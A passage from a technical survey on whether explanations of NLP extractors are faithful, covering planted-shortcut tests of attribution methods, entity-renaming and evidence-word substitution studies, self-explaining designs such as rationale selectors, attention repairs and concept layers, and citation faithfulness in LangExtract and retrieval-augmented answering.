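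They then checked that the model had learned the shortcut. On new texts containing the planted tokens, it was at least 99.7 percent accurate. A model trained on the original data scored 50 percent on the same texts, no better than chance, so nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Since the first model must have used the planted tokens, a faithful explanation should rank them at the top.

Some shortcuts used one token, some also required a second token to be present, and some depended on the order of two tokens. The table gives the share of planted tokens that each method ranked at the top for BERT on short film reviews.

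| Method | One token | Second token required | Order of two tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Gradient, averaged with signs | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients, blank-marker baseline | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| LIME, best setting | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 |

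Small choices in a method's design had a large effect on its score. The first two methods use the same gradient, but the second averages its components, so positive and negative values can cancel. Changing the baseline more than doubled the score of integrated gradients for the one-token shortcut.

The ranking changed with the kind of model. In an LSTM, gradient times input found every one-token shortcut, while gradient saliency found only about half of the planted tokens in most of the two-token tests. But gradient times input's score fell from 1.0 to 0.35 on longer film reviews when the shortcut required a second token. An engineer should therefore run the test on the extractor in question, with a shortcut like the one they suspect.

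Passing is still only a minimum requirement. Madsen and colleagues consider planted shortcuts the most valid of the earlier tests they reviewed, but note that a model may behave very differently on texts without a shortcut. A method that finds an invented token that always determines the label could miss a subtler combination of ordinary words. Bastings and colleagues also tested only English texts with two possible labels.

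When adapting the test to extraction, it matters where the token is placed. Suppose an engineer adds an invented word next to building names in the training data and labels all those buildings as Swedish. A method that scores words should then highlight the invented word. But a method that returns whole sentences would probably return sentence 4 of the orchestra passage, which contains Riddarhuset and is also part of the human evidence. The result would look right to a reader even though the extractor had used only the invented word.

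The engineer could avoid this by planting the word in sentence 3, which is about the orchestra's players and contains nothing about the building's location. If the method returned sentence 3, it would pass the test. A real shortcut such as "-huset" occurs inside a sentence that people also cite, so sentence-level evidence can't reveal it.

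## Substituting names and evidence words

Substitution can give a text a new meaning, while deletion only leaves a gap. A researcher who knows which words state a fact can change those words and keep the names, or change the names and keep the evidence. *Did the Models Understand Documents?* (Chen, Chen and Zhou, 2023) tests both kinds of change on relation extractors trained on DocRED.

### Evidence at the level of words

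Their annotators marked 27,732 evidence words for 7,342 facts in 699 documents, or just under four per fact. To catch evidence they had overlooked, they masked the marked words and checked whether a reader could still infer the fact. If so, they marked more words, and other annotators in turn repeated the check until nobody had anything to add.

Chen and colleagues then ran integrated gradients on two extractors. The method gave much of the credit to entity names, full stops and other words with no connection to the relation. One extractor, for example, correctly returned Czech citizenship for the gymnast Věra Čáslavská. The annotators had relied on "their nation", but the extractor's highest-ranked words included "and" and "1960".

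They measured the disagreement with mean average precision (MAP), a score also used for recommender systems. For one fact, let P(i) be the share of the top i words that are human evidence, and let e(i) be 1 if the word at rank i is evidence and 0 if not. The score for the top K words is

AP(K) = (1/K) Σᵢ P(i) e(i), for i from 1 to K

and MAP(K) is its average over all facts. Suppose a fact has two evidence words, and attribution ranks them first and third. Then P(1) is 1 and P(3) is 2/3, so AP(4) is (1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42.

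Chen and colleagues found that MAP stayed below 10 percent for every extractor they measured, and they concluded that the extractors don't understand documents as people do. But the scale is misleading, because the formula divides by K and not by the number of evidence words. In the example, even a perfect ranking would score only 2/4 = 0.5. With an average of 3.8 evidence words per fact, the score for a perfect ranking falls to 10 percent when K is 38, and it is lower still at 50 and 100, which are among the values of K they mention.

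Small values of K are more informative. MAP(1) is the share of facts whose top-ranked word the annotators had marked as evidence, and it was below one in ten. A random ranking of a 200-word document would put an evidence word first for about one fact in fifty.

MAP still measures only agreement with people. A low score could mean the extractor used strange words, or that integrated gradients credited the wrong ones. The second possibility is serious because, in Bastings and colleagues' tests on BERT, integrated gradients with the same zero baseline ranked only 29 percent of planted one-token shortcuts at the top. Chen and colleagues didn't try removing the full stops, so their results can't show whether the extractors needed them.

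### Six changes to the documents

Their other tests don't have this problem, because they change the input and record the output. When the extractors received only the names of two entities, they still reached an F1 of 53 percent, about 85 percent of their original score. Unlike the names-only model that Tang and colleagues trained, these extractors had learned from complete documents. The score fell when the word with the most credit was inserted between the two names. The word may have been useless, or the resulting string may have been too unlike normal text.

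The result shows that names are often enough, but an extractor given a whole document might still use the rest of it. Chen and colleagues therefore altered the documents in six ways and tested six extractors on them. On the unaltered documents, the extractors had F1 scores between 61 and 67.

| Change | Appropriate response | Result across the six extractors |
|---|---|---|
| Mask all evidence words for a fact | Drop the relation | Kept 79 to 89 percent of positive predictions |
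| Reverse the meaning of an evidence word | Drop the relation | Kept 90 to 95 percent |
| Replace an evidence word with a synonym | Keep the relation | Kept 93 to 99 percent |
| Mask all names | Keep what the text still supports | F1 of 6 to 35 |
| Shuffle the names within a document | Follow the altered text | F1 of 14 to 23 |
| Insert names absent from the training data | Keep the relation | F1 of 6 to 8 |

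One document gave the start of World War II as September 1, 1939. The extractor dropped the relation when Chen and colleagues masked "starting at", but when they changed the phrase to "ending at", it still returned that date as the start of the war. The answer is historically correct, but the edited text no longer supported it.

An extractor that still outputs a fact after the evidence for it has been masked is failing at its task, whatever the reason. We can infer less from this about how the extractor reached its original answer. It may have used the evidence words when they were present and relied on the remaining names and topic only after they were masked. In an article about a Czech gymnastics team, for example, Czech citizenship is still a good guess without the evidence words.

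Another weakness of the antonym test is that its edits do not always reverse the fact. Chen and colleagues assumed that they did when they replaced the first suitable evidence word with a dictionary antonym or added "not" after a form of "be". For example, a hall that "is not a popular venue in Stockholm" is still in Stockholm, so some of the unchanged predictions may have been correct.

The synonym test shows how often predictions change when the meaning doesn't. The BERT version of ATLOP, one of the extractors, changed 9.6 percent of its predictions when evidence words were replaced with antonyms and 6.5 percent when they were replaced with synonyms. Only the difference, about 3 points, suggests any response to meaning. Across all six extractors, the difference was between 3 and 7 points. These figures are rough because the tests covered different facts, 2,002 for antonyms and 5,321 for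 synonyms.

These results also show that MAP is a poor guide to which extractor follows the text. Chen and colleagues claim that extractors with higher MAP are more robust, and the ranking of five extractors by MAP roughly matched their ranking under masked evidence and antonyms. But ATLOP with BERT, which had the highest MAP, had the smallest difference between its results with antonyms and with synonyms, while SSAN, one of the two with the lowest MAP, had the largest. With all names masked, SSAN also kept an F1 of 35.4, compared with 6.4 for ATLOP with BERT.

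Chen and colleagues recommend training extractors on human evidence, and cite the good results of EIDER, a model by Xie and colleagues that uses predicted evidence sentences. But EIDER kept 85 percent of its positive predictions when the evidence words were masked, about the same share as the other models.

### Renaming entities without changing their type

Unseen names caused the largest drop, cutting the F1 of the highest-scoring extractor from 67.12 to 7.57. Chen and colleagues take this as proof that the extractors base their predictions on names. Meng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Document-Level Relation Extraction Models to Entity Name Variations*, objected that the replacements could change an entity's type, so that the original answer is no longer correct. For instance, if a hospital's name replaces "Sony Music", the text no longer names anyone's record label.

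They repeated the test with stricter rules. They linked each entity to Wikidata, looked up its specific type, and chose a replacement of the same type with enough alternative names. For example, "Sony Music" and "Sony" became "Matador Records" and "Matador" throughout a document, which preserved the links between mentions. They renamed more than 92 percent of entities this way.

F1 fell by 21 to 31 percent of its original value. On Re-DocRED, the best extractor fell from 79.3 to 57.0. The design that had dropped to 7.57 in Chen and colleagues' test fell only from 64.0 to 50.3 on DocRED, though the two teams used different documents. The kind of names inserted therefore probably caused most of the drop in Chen and colleagues' test, but F1 still falls substantially when the inserted names are of the right type.

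The loss was almost entirely in recall. For one extractor on Re-DocRED, precision fell from 84.6 to 81.5 and recall from 65.5 to 37.3. A user would see few additional errors in the database and might not notice that many facts were missing. The relative loss was about twice as large for facts that span more than one sentence as for facts within a single sentence.

Even these replacements were less common than the originals. In Re-DocRED, the median renamed entity appeared in 81 Wikidata relations and its replacement in 13, and the share of mentions that also occurred in the training data fell from 27 to 7 percent. The extractors therefore lost both name shortcuts and the benefit of prior exposure to the entities, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

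When Meng and colleagues added renamed documents to the training data, using different new names from those in the test, the best extractor's F1 on the renamed test rose from 57.0 to 68.9. Its F1 on the original test fell by less than 2 points. The added training recovered over half of the F1 lost to renaming, so the renamed documents contained usable information that the extractor trained only on the original documents had missed.

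He and colleagues found something similar for single sentences. They chose replacement names that a language model rated as natural in the sentence, so odd wording is a less likely cause of the loss. Training with renamed sentences and a second correction raised F1 on their renamed test by 18 points, compared with about 1 point without the renaming. *Consistent Document-Level Relation Extraction via Counterfactuals* (2024) reports that extractors trained only on factual documents are highly inconsistent when entities are replaced, and that training on altered documents helps.

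### How much comes from context?

*Learning from Context or Names?* (Peng, Gao and colleagues, 2020) compared extractors given a whole sentence, the sentence with both names blanked out, or the two names alone. *Interpretability Analysis for Named Entity Recognition to Understand System Predictions* (Agarwal, Yang and colleagues, 2020) made a similar comparison for entity recognition, testing whether models predict a word's type from the word itself or from its surroundings. The table shows their results for BERT. All are F1 scores in percent except Wiki80, which is accuracy.

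| Task and dataset | Full input | Context only | Names or words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations, TACRED | 68.3 | 57.0 | 46.6 |
| Relations, Wiki80 | 91.3 | 81.0 | 78.1 |
| Relations, ChemProt (biomedical) | 79.2 | 77.7 | 46.3 |
| Entities, CoNLL news | 92.5 | 51.6 | 80.3 |
| Entities, MUC-6 news | 96.7 | 73.5 | 76.5 |

The two partial scores often add up to far more than the full score because names and context provide much of the same information, so we can't say what percentage of the result comes from names. Reliance on names varies widely between datasets. On ChemProt, names added almost nothing to the score from context alone, while *More Data, More Relations, More Context and More Openness* (2020) describes cases where names alone did better than text with the names masked.

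Much of what names contribute to relation extraction is information about type, which is legitimate evidence because knowing that something is a date, for example, rules out most relations. When Peng and colleagues replaced each name in TACRED with its type, such as "person" or "date", BERT scored 68.6, slightly higher than with the names. But the names also caused errors. Given the statement that a woman "was born in Washington state", BERT predicted that it was her state of residence, possibly because Washington had appeared only with that relation in training.

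They also examined sentences that BERT got wrong only when the names were blanked out. In 58 percent of them, blanking the names had removed information that a person would also need, or had made the sentence ambiguous. The other 42 percent still stated the relation clearly. A drop in performance after masking names therefore reflects both a lack of necessary information and the model's failure to understand sentences that are still clear.

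In entity recognition, context can mislead people as well as models. Agarwal and colleagues took 200 words that an LSTM had mislabeled from context alone, hid each word, and asked people to infer its type. The majority answer was correct for only 23.5 percent of the words. For most of the rest, people agreed on a wrong type, so a recognizer that relied more on context would have made the same mistakes.

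BERT scored low on context alone partly because Agarwal and colleagues hid words only during testing, which made the input unfamiliar. The LSTM they trained on context alone scored 59.8 on the CoNLL data, still well below the 77.2 of a simple classifier that used only single words. However, unfamiliar names don't always hurt performance. *FLUKE* (2025) found that entity recognizers usually did better on names from non-English-speaking places.

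### Tests on language models

Meng and colleagues also gave their renamed documents to two language models, with three worked examples in the prompt. F1 fell from 32.4 to 23.1 for GPT-4 Turbo and from 16.0 to 13.0 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Both models scored far below the specialized extractors even before the renaming, and both are now old.

The closest recent repeat is Efeoglu and Paschke's *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (2026), which asked five open models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, to choose among three relations for a pair of entities in a sentence. In one setting, masking the names lowered the F1 of a Llama model from 47.3 to 34.6 but raised that of Flan-T5 from 40.2 to 49.3. Using invented names lowered the F1 of one Qwen model from 24.9 to 3.8 and left Llama's almost unchanged, though the software that inserted those names missed some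 of the originals. The results show that changing the names can greatly affect a language model's performance, but not in a consistent direction.

Zhan, Wang and Huang (2026), in *Assessment of Generative Named Entity Recognition*, tested memorization differently, by replacing type labels such as "person" with arbitrary letters. After training, the average F1 of eight language models changed by less than 0.2 points. They conclude that the models don't rely on memorized pairs of entities and labels. But the names were still in the text, so a model that had memorized Havel as a person could learn to write "B" instead of "person". Surface cues can mislead stronger models. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) describes GPT-4o failing to recognize "Adomite" as a person's name, possibly because many minerals end in "-ite".

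The closest test for evidence words is in *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*. Removing the human-annotated evidence from documents lowered GPT-4's accuracy on five classification tasks by 6 to 24 points. This suggests that GPT-4 used the evidence, but the experiment removed passages rather than reversing their meaning. Nobody appears to have repeated Chen and colleagues' evidence-word substitutions in 2025 or 2026 on a language model that writes out relations as records.

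### Four versions of one passage

Such a test could change the name and the evidence separately. For the Riddarhuset record, an engineer could rename the building "Unity Hall" and also rewrite the passage so that Stockholm is a town in Maine. The rewrite would have to remove other signs of Sweden, such as the Royal Swedish Opera. Repeating the test with several building names would guard against one odd name causing the result.

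Three imaginary extractors might then return these countries:

| Building | Stockholm's location in the text | Follows the text | Uses the ending "-huset" | Recalls that Stockholm is in Sweden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Riddarhuset | Sweden | Sweden | Sweden | Sweden |
| Riddarhuset | Maine | United States | Sweden | Sweden |
| Unity Hall | Sweden | Sweden | No answer | Sweden |
| Unity Hall | Maine | United States | No answer | Sweden |

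All three extractors answer correctly on the original passage. A heat map highlighting "Stockholm" could be faithful for the first and third, since both depend on that word. But only the first changes its answer when the passage is edited to put Stockholm in another country.

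## Extractors built or trained to explain themselves

Some researchers have changed the extractor itself instead of testing explanations of a finished one. They restrict its computation so that part of the explanation is correct by design, or train it so that its attention weights better match its behavior. Each approach can be judged by what it guarantees, what its inventors measured, and how much accuracy it loses.

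### Labels borrowed from training examples

Ouchi, Suzuki and colleagues (2020), in *Instance-Based Learning of Span Representations*, built an entity recognizer that labels a span by comparing it with labeled spans from the training data. An encoder turns each span into a vector h. The dot product of two vectors measures how similar the spans are, and a softmax turns the similarities into weights. For a new span i and a training span j,

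P(j | i) = exp(hᵢ · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(hᵢ · hₖ)

The probability of a label is the total weight of the training spans that have it. Suppose the recognizer compares "Bank of America" with only three training spans, with these invented similarities:

| Training span | Label | Similarity | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| "World Bank" | organization | 2.0 | 0.47 |
| "Colombia" | location | 1.6 | 0.32 |
| "Scotland" | location | 1.2 | 0.21 |

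The most similar span is an organization, but the recognizer returns "location" because the two locations have a combined weight of 0.53. If "Scotland" were removed, the weight of "World Bank" would rise to 0.60 and the label would change. This calculation keeps the vectors fixed, but retraining without "Scotland" would change them too. Influence functions try to estimate the effect of that retraining.

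The formula is the same softmax that Lin and colleagues used for attention, but the weights are easier to interpret. Each weight multiplies an annotator's label instead of a vector, so the weight is the training span's whole contribution.

This design did not reduce accuracy. On news text, Ouchi and colleagues measured an F1 of 90.7 both for their recognizer and for a version with an ordinary classifier as its last step. On biomedical text with nested entities, the recognizer scored 74.2 and the classifier version 73.8. To save time, the recognizer compares a new sentence with only the 50 training sentences whose average word vectors are most similar, so a relevant example outside those 50 has no influence on the prediction.

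The evidence for interpretability consists of examples. For the cricketer "Tom Moody", the five nearest training spans were all people. The recognizer wrongly labeled "Air France" as a location, and the nearest spans to that name were Colombia, Scotland, Nigeria, Gaza and Romania. Ouchi and colleagues conclude that place names caused the error. This must be right in one sense, because the place names supplied the weight that decided the label.

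But the neighbors don't explain why the airline's vector was close to those of countries. The cause may have been the word "France" or the possessive "'s" after the name, which also follows "Nigeria" in one of the retrieved sentences. The similarity comes from a recurrent network that is no easier to interpret than the one in an ordinary recognizer, so an engineer would still have to edit the sentence and run the model again to find out.

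### Predictors that read only a selection

Another design limits which words the predicting network receives. Lei and colleagues introduced it for text in 2016, according to *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025). One network, the selector, reads the whole text and gives each word a probability of being kept. A random draw from these probabilities produces a mask of zeros and ones, and a second network, the predictor, receives only the words marked 1. The predictor learns to give the correct label, and the selector learns to keep words that help the predictor do so. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) describes additional penalties that keep the selections short and the words together.

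The design guarantees that the predictor used no word outside the selection, so a separate sufficiency test is unnecessary. The selection also resembles the predictor's training input, which consisted of selections rather than complete texts.

However, the selector has access to the whole text, so its choice of words can signal an answer to the predictor. *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* (2021) describes a hypothetical selector that keeps the first word of a text if the answer is positive and the first two if it is negative, so the predictor only has to count the words. In an example from *A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* (2019), the selector keeps a comma for one class and a period for the other. In both cases, accuracy could be high and the guarantee would still hold. According to *This Reads Like That* (2023), Jacovi and Goldberg called such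 selections "Trojan explanations".

A user would soon notice that the evidence was a comma, but the "-huset" shortcut would be harder to detect. A selector might keep a sentence mentioning Sweden whenever a building's name has that ending. For Riddarhuset, it would keep the sentence that Stockholm is the capital of Sweden, and the predictor would return Sweden. The sentence looks like sensible evidence and the predictor did use it, but the selector chose the country from the ending of the building's name.

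*A Game Theoretic Approach to Class-wise Selective Rationalization* counters the punctuation code by training a second selector to imitate the first one's selections using texts from another class. The second selector can easily find commas in any text, so the code no longer distinguishes the classes. This offers no obvious protection against the "-huset" selector, whose selections contain real evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg proposed the predict-select-verify procedure that Tang and colleagues used on scan reports. It prevents the selector from influencing the answer, but no longer guarantees that the rest of the text played no part.

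*The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models* argues that if we can't understand why the selector chose a passage, accepting its choice is no different from accepting the output of an ordinary network. This seems correct about explaining the whole decision, but I would put it less strongly for a person checking a record, who at least gets a short passage to compare with the record.

These systems have also been hard to train. *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025) reports that systems built on pretrained language models still make worse selections than those built on small recurrent networks.

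### Two repairs to attention

In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained attention on evidence marked by people. Their task, a form of relation extraction, was to determine whether the first of two marked entities in a sentence views or affects the second positively or negatively. In "Socialized medicine will hurt Medicare", the relation is negative and the evidence is the word "hurt".

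They started from an extractor designed for slot filling and added a term to its training loss:

L = L_prediction + λ KL(A ‖ Â)

Â stands for the model's attention weights. A is a target that divides the attention equally among the evidence words, or among all the words if the entities have no relation. The second term measures how far the weights are from this target, and λ sets how much that term counts. Accuracy or F1 rose by 4.9 to 8.3 points in all four comparisons. Evidence for just 100 examples raised the score by about 2.5 points.

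To check faithfulness, Zhong and colleagues masked each word in turn to find the one whose absence lowered the model's confidence most. They then counted how many words a person would have to check, starting from the highest attention weight, before reaching it. On a dataset of statements about who or what helps or harms whom, the repair reduced the average for correct predictions from 8.5 words to 2.0. Before the repair, 78 percent of the attention went to words ranked above the most influential one, compared with an expected 50 percent for random weights, so the original heat maps were worse than random weights for finding that word.

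The repair failed on their other dataset, MPQA, which covers opinions in news articles. Training made the attention weights more plausible there but did not make them faithful. Accuracy improved on MPQA too, and crowd workers preferred the new heat maps in 35 percent of comparisons and the old ones in 18 percent, with the rest tied. But a person checking words in order of attention would have had to check 17 on average to find the most influential one, and the words ranked above it held 69 percent of the attention.

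Zhong and colleagues suspect that the annotations caused the problem. The evidence marked in MPQA is often longer than necessary, as in "dissatisfaction over", and the training target gives "over" as much attention as "dissatisfaction". The recurrent encoder may have made this worse, because it can copy information about "dissatisfaction" into the vector for "over". The model could then attend to "over" while its answer still depended on "dissatisfaction".

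Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, tackled that mixing directly, without human evidence. Mixing makes a text's word vectors alike, and they measured this likeness by conicity, the average cosine between each of the m vectors and their mean h̄:

conicity = (1/m) Σᵢ cos(hᵢ, h̄)

Vectors that all point the same way have a conicity of 1. For 100 vectors of equal length at right angles to one another, it is 1/√100 = 0.1. Ordinary LSTMs had conicities from 0.43 to 0.77. Mohankumar and colleagues added conicity to the training loss as a penalty, which lowered it to between 0.04 and 0.24. The table gives four of their 14 comparisons, with accuracy in percent.

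| Task | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, with penalty | Conicity, ordinary | Conicity, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 89.5 | 88.5 | 0.69 | 0.08 |
| Diabetes | 92.3 | 92.0 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Anemia | 88.5 | 90.1 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Questions about news articles | 63.1 | 58.2 | 0.45 | 0.06 |

The paper calls the accuracy comparable, and for most tasks it was. The largest loss, nearly five points, was on questions about news articles. That task is the most like slot filling, so the loss matters for anyone designing an extractor.

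After the repair, shuffling the attention weights changed the output much more. This follows almost directly from making the vectors less alike, so a comparison at the level of words is better evidence. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a selector to find a small set of words from which each model could still predict well. On film reviews, the share of attention on these words rose from 47 to 76 percent. In restaurant and business reviews, the share on punctuation fell from 29 to 3 percent. People also preferred the new heat maps, but their preference is evidence of plausibility rather than faithfulness.

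Both repairs used recurrent networks. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, tested a third repair on five encoders, including BERT. They multiplied each word's attention weight by a learned score that depends on the word but not on its context. With one common type of attention, the repair helped only when words were ranked by attention weight times gradient. Deleting the top-ranked word then changed 14.0 percent of decisions, up from 11.7. When words were ranked by attention weight alone, the figure fell from 8.4 to 7.3 percent.

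### Decisions that follow from smaller decisions

A model can also make many small decisions and combine them by a fixed rule. The best examples are textual inference models, which decide whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). These models don't extract records, but one could use them to check a record rewritten as a hypothesis, such as "Riddarhuset is in Sweden".

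Stacey, Dubossarsky and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Reasoning with Span-Level Predictions for Interpretable and Robust NLI Models*, divide the hypothesis into spans. In one example, the premise describes a man in a black wetsuit walking out of the water. The hypothesis adds that he is "carrying a surfboard", and the model marks only that span as neutral. The answer for the whole hypothesis then follows from three rules:

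1. If any span contradicts the premise, the answer is "contradiction".
2. If no span does, but at least one is neutral, the answer is "neutral".
3. Otherwise the answer is "entailment".

The same rules let the model learn without labeled spans. If the correct answer is "entailment", training pushes the neutral and contradiction scores of every span toward 0. If it is "contradiction", training pushes the highest contradiction score toward 1, whichever span has it.

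On SNLI, a large set of sentence pairs based on image captions, the model was 90.3 percent accurate, compared with 90.8 percent for an ordinary BERT model. Earlier systems with similar logic had lost between 3 and 10 points. Stacey and colleagues also checked the spans containing words that people had marked as decisive. The model labeled 84.8 percent of these spans correctly, and 88.3 percent when it was trained on human explanations.

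The rules guarantee which spans produced the answer, and the model masks the rest of the hypothesis while it judges each span, so the masked text can't influence that judgment. Tracing answers to spans has exposed some odd decisions, such as treating "a man" as entailed by a premise about a tattooed basketball player that gave no gender. But Stacey and colleagues acknowledge that each span decision is no more interpretable than an ordinary network's output and may still depend on a shortcut.

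The explanation also concerns the hypothesis rather than the passage. If the model accepted the hypothesis "Riddarhuset is in Sweden", it would have found no fault with any part of it but would not identify the sentences in the passage that support it.

*Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) presents JEDI, a model that instead finds spans in the premise that each state a fact, then judges the hypothesis against each span. It borrows methods from relation extractors. When the hypothesis is that a publisher bought the *Ottawa Sun* in the late nineties, the deciding span dates the purchase to 1988.

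JEDI also makes a global judgment, based on the whole text, before it considers any span. It returns "contradiction" only if both the global judgment and at least one span support that answer, and it treats "entailment" the same way. In all other cases it returns "neutral". Popovič and Färber write that every prediction can be traced to a span, but this isn't true of "neutral", which the global judgment can produce alone. Using the global judgment made a big difference to accuracy on ANLI, a set of deliberately difficult examples:

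| Model | Accuracy on ANLI | Accuracy on HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 68.1 | 79.1 |
| JEDI | 65.6 | 76.9 |
| JEDI without the global judgment | 59.7 | 73.3 |
| JEDI with whole sentences as spans | 67.9 | 83.1 |
| Classifier of single words, trained on evidence | 65.8 | 33.0 |

HANS tests whether a model relies on superficial overlap between sentences. The single-word classifier gave the most detailed evidence and did almost as well as the others on ANLI, but it failed on HANS. The version that used whole sentences did best among the interpretable ones on both tests, so a designer who can accept a coarser explanation may lose almost no accuracy.

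JEDI's spans also provide a weaker guarantee than Stacey and colleagues' masked spans, because its encoder reads the premise and hypothesis together before the model forms any span vectors. A vector labeled "in 1988" may therefore contain information from elsewhere in the text.

### Language models with named concepts

In August 2026, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues at the company Guide Labs applied the idea to general language models in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They set two conditions for a faithful explanation. *Agreement* means that the explanation's scores predict, within a stated tolerance, what happens when someone alters the input or a value inside the model. *Validity* means that the model's training covered alterations of that kind. Deletion tests on ordinary extractors often fail the validity condition.

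Their model, Steerling-8B, has 8 billion parameters and learned by filling in text in which random words had been replaced by a mask. A masked word is therefore a normal input for it. To meet the condition of agreement, they inserted a layer of "concepts" just before the output. The score of an output word y is an exact sum of three parts:

score(y) = named concepts + unnamed concepts + remainder

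Each concept's contribution to the score of y is its activation, a number between 0 and 1, times its fixed effect on that score. An automated system had labeled about 33,700 named concepts, such as topics and tones, throughout the training text. The model learned roughly three times as many unnamed concepts by itself. The remainder is whatever is not captured by the concepts.

Suppose the score for "Sweden" is 8, with 2 from named concepts, 5 from unnamed ones and 1 from the remainder. If an engineer sets the named concepts in this layer to zero, the score falls by exactly 2. Madsen and colleagues measure the share of the score that passes through concepts, using absolute values. This share is 7/8 = 0.875 in the example, and it averaged 0.876 for Steerling-8B. The measure includes unnamed concepts, so a high share does not mean that named concepts account for most of the score. In the example,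 they account for only a quarter.

A concept's name can also be incomplete. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a concept called "sports" that also carries information about gender. Its name would mislead even though its contribution to the score would be correct. A language model rated how well the concepts' names fit the words the concepts promote, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5.

To score input words, Steerling-8B uses integrated gradients with the mask as the baseline. This is a better baseline than a vector of zeros, which does not appear in an ordinary model's training inputs. But the method also evaluates points between the mask and the real word, and these did not appear in Steerling-8B's training inputs. The condition of agreement requires word scores to predict the effect of masking a word, but none of the paper's four measures of interpretability tests this.

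The loss in accuracy appears moderate. Steerling-8B's average benchmark score was within about 10 percent of the scores of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. That comparison can't isolate the effect of the concepts, because the models also differ in data and design, so Madsen and colleagues trained smaller models with and without the concept layer. They found that the layer reduced performance slightly and that this reduction did not grow with scale. All four interpretability measures improved as they used more computation.

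The model can also retrieve training texts that resemble its output, but Madsen and colleagues stress that this similarity does not show that the texts influenced the output. Ouchi and colleagues' recognizer, by contrast, takes its label from the spans it retrieves.

Steerling-8B's guarantee covers the last step, from concepts to words, and its designers don't claim that the whole network is understandable. If it wrote "country: Sweden" for Riddarhuset, the sum might show that a concept for Swedish geography had raised the score, but not whether the sentence about the capital or the ending "-huset" had activated that concept. An engineer could mask each in turn, and with this model a large drop in the score would be harder to dismiss as a reaction to unfamiliar input.

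## Quotations and stated reasons from language-model extractors

A general language model can fill in a record and justify it in the same text. An engineer lists the fields in a prompt, adds an example or two, and asks for a quotation or a sentence of explanation beside each value. The model writes all of this token by token, so the quotation can be wrong in the same ways as the value.

### How a quotation gets its position

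LangExtract, a free library by Google engineers, is a current tool of this kind. The user describes the task and supplies a worked example, and the model returns a list of items. Each item has a class, text that the model should copy word for word from the document, and optional attributes. In *Introducing LangExtract*, Goel and Kiraly (2025) promise that the library maps every extracted entity to its "exact character offsets" in the source, so that reviewers can see it highlighted. The same promise appears in the documentation on the software index PyPI (*LangExtract*).

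The model writes only the words, and ordinary software then searches the document for their position. This helps catch errors, because a model sometimes copies an item from the worked example instead of the input. If the software can't find the item in the input, it leaves the position blank, and the user can filter the item out. A name that occurs in both texts would pass, even if the model copied it from the example.

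"Exact" also needs qualification, because a code change on GitHub shows that LangExtract has settings for approximate matching, including a threshold for how close the match must be. HexDocs' *Alignment and Spans* documents an outside developer's version for another programming language. When that version's first method can't place an item, it takes the first spot where the words occur. If that fails, it accepts a match with only the opening words, and as a last resort it accepts a stretch of text that shares enough words in the same order. "Stockholm" occurs in sentences 1 and 4 of the orchestra passage, so the first-occurrence rule would highlight sentence 1 even if the model had copied the word from sentence 4.

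The position also applies only to the copied text, not to the attributes. LangExtract's demonstration uses a line about Lady Juliet gazing at the stars. The documentation suggests that a user could also request an attribute identifying her as a Capulet daughter, which the line doesn't mention and the model would have to add from its training data. The highlight would still fall on Juliet's name. Goel and Kiraly present this use of outside knowledge as a feature but warn that its accuracy depends on the model and the prompt. If "country: Sweden" were an attribute of Riddarhuset, the highlight would show where the building's name appears but give no source for the country.

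### A quotation can exist and still be wrong

Suppose an extractor reads a brain scan report and returns "mass effect: present" with the quotation "mass effect". The software finds those words in the report, but the full sentence is "There is no mass effect," which contradicts the extracted value. To check whether the report supports the value, a person has to read the surrounding text, or a textual inference model has to compare that text with the value.

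If the report did describe mass effect, the quotation would support the value, but the extractor might still have relied on a different sentence or on how often such reports contain the finding. Only a test that changes the report can show what the extractor relied on.

### Citations added after the answer

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, drew the same distinction between support and use for systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. A citation is correct if the document supports the statement. It is faithful if the document was also among those the model retrieved and had a causal effect on the statement. This is stricter than Jacovi and Goldberg's use of the word. A citation to a document that misled the model would describe the model's process accurately, but it would not be faithful under this definition because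 the document doesn't support the statement.

Wallat and colleagues use the term post-rationalization for when a model produces an answer first and then finds a document to cite for it. For example, a model that can name the capital of Germany without consulting a document might write "Berlin" and then look for a document that mentions Berlin. The citation is wrong if that document is about Berlin's nightlife, but if it states that Berlin is the capital, the citation looks exactly like one from a model that got the answer there.

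They tested Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere trained to answer with sources. Under Cohere's standard prompt, the model predicts which documents are relevant and which it should cite, writes an answer without citations, and then writes it again with citations. The experiment had four steps:

1. The model answered a real user's question from five Wikipedia passages.
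2. The researchers took a statement it had cited, typically two to four tokens long, such as "Emperor penguin", and added it to the end of a different document.
3. The model answered again with the altered document in its input.
4. The researchers checked whether it now cited that document for the statement.

A stray "Emperor penguin" tells the model nothing about penguins, so they took a citation to it as a sign of word matching.

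| Document that received the phrase | Cited for it |
|---|---|
| Random document | 12% |
| Relevant according to the model, but not cited before | 57% |
| Cited before for something else | 55% |

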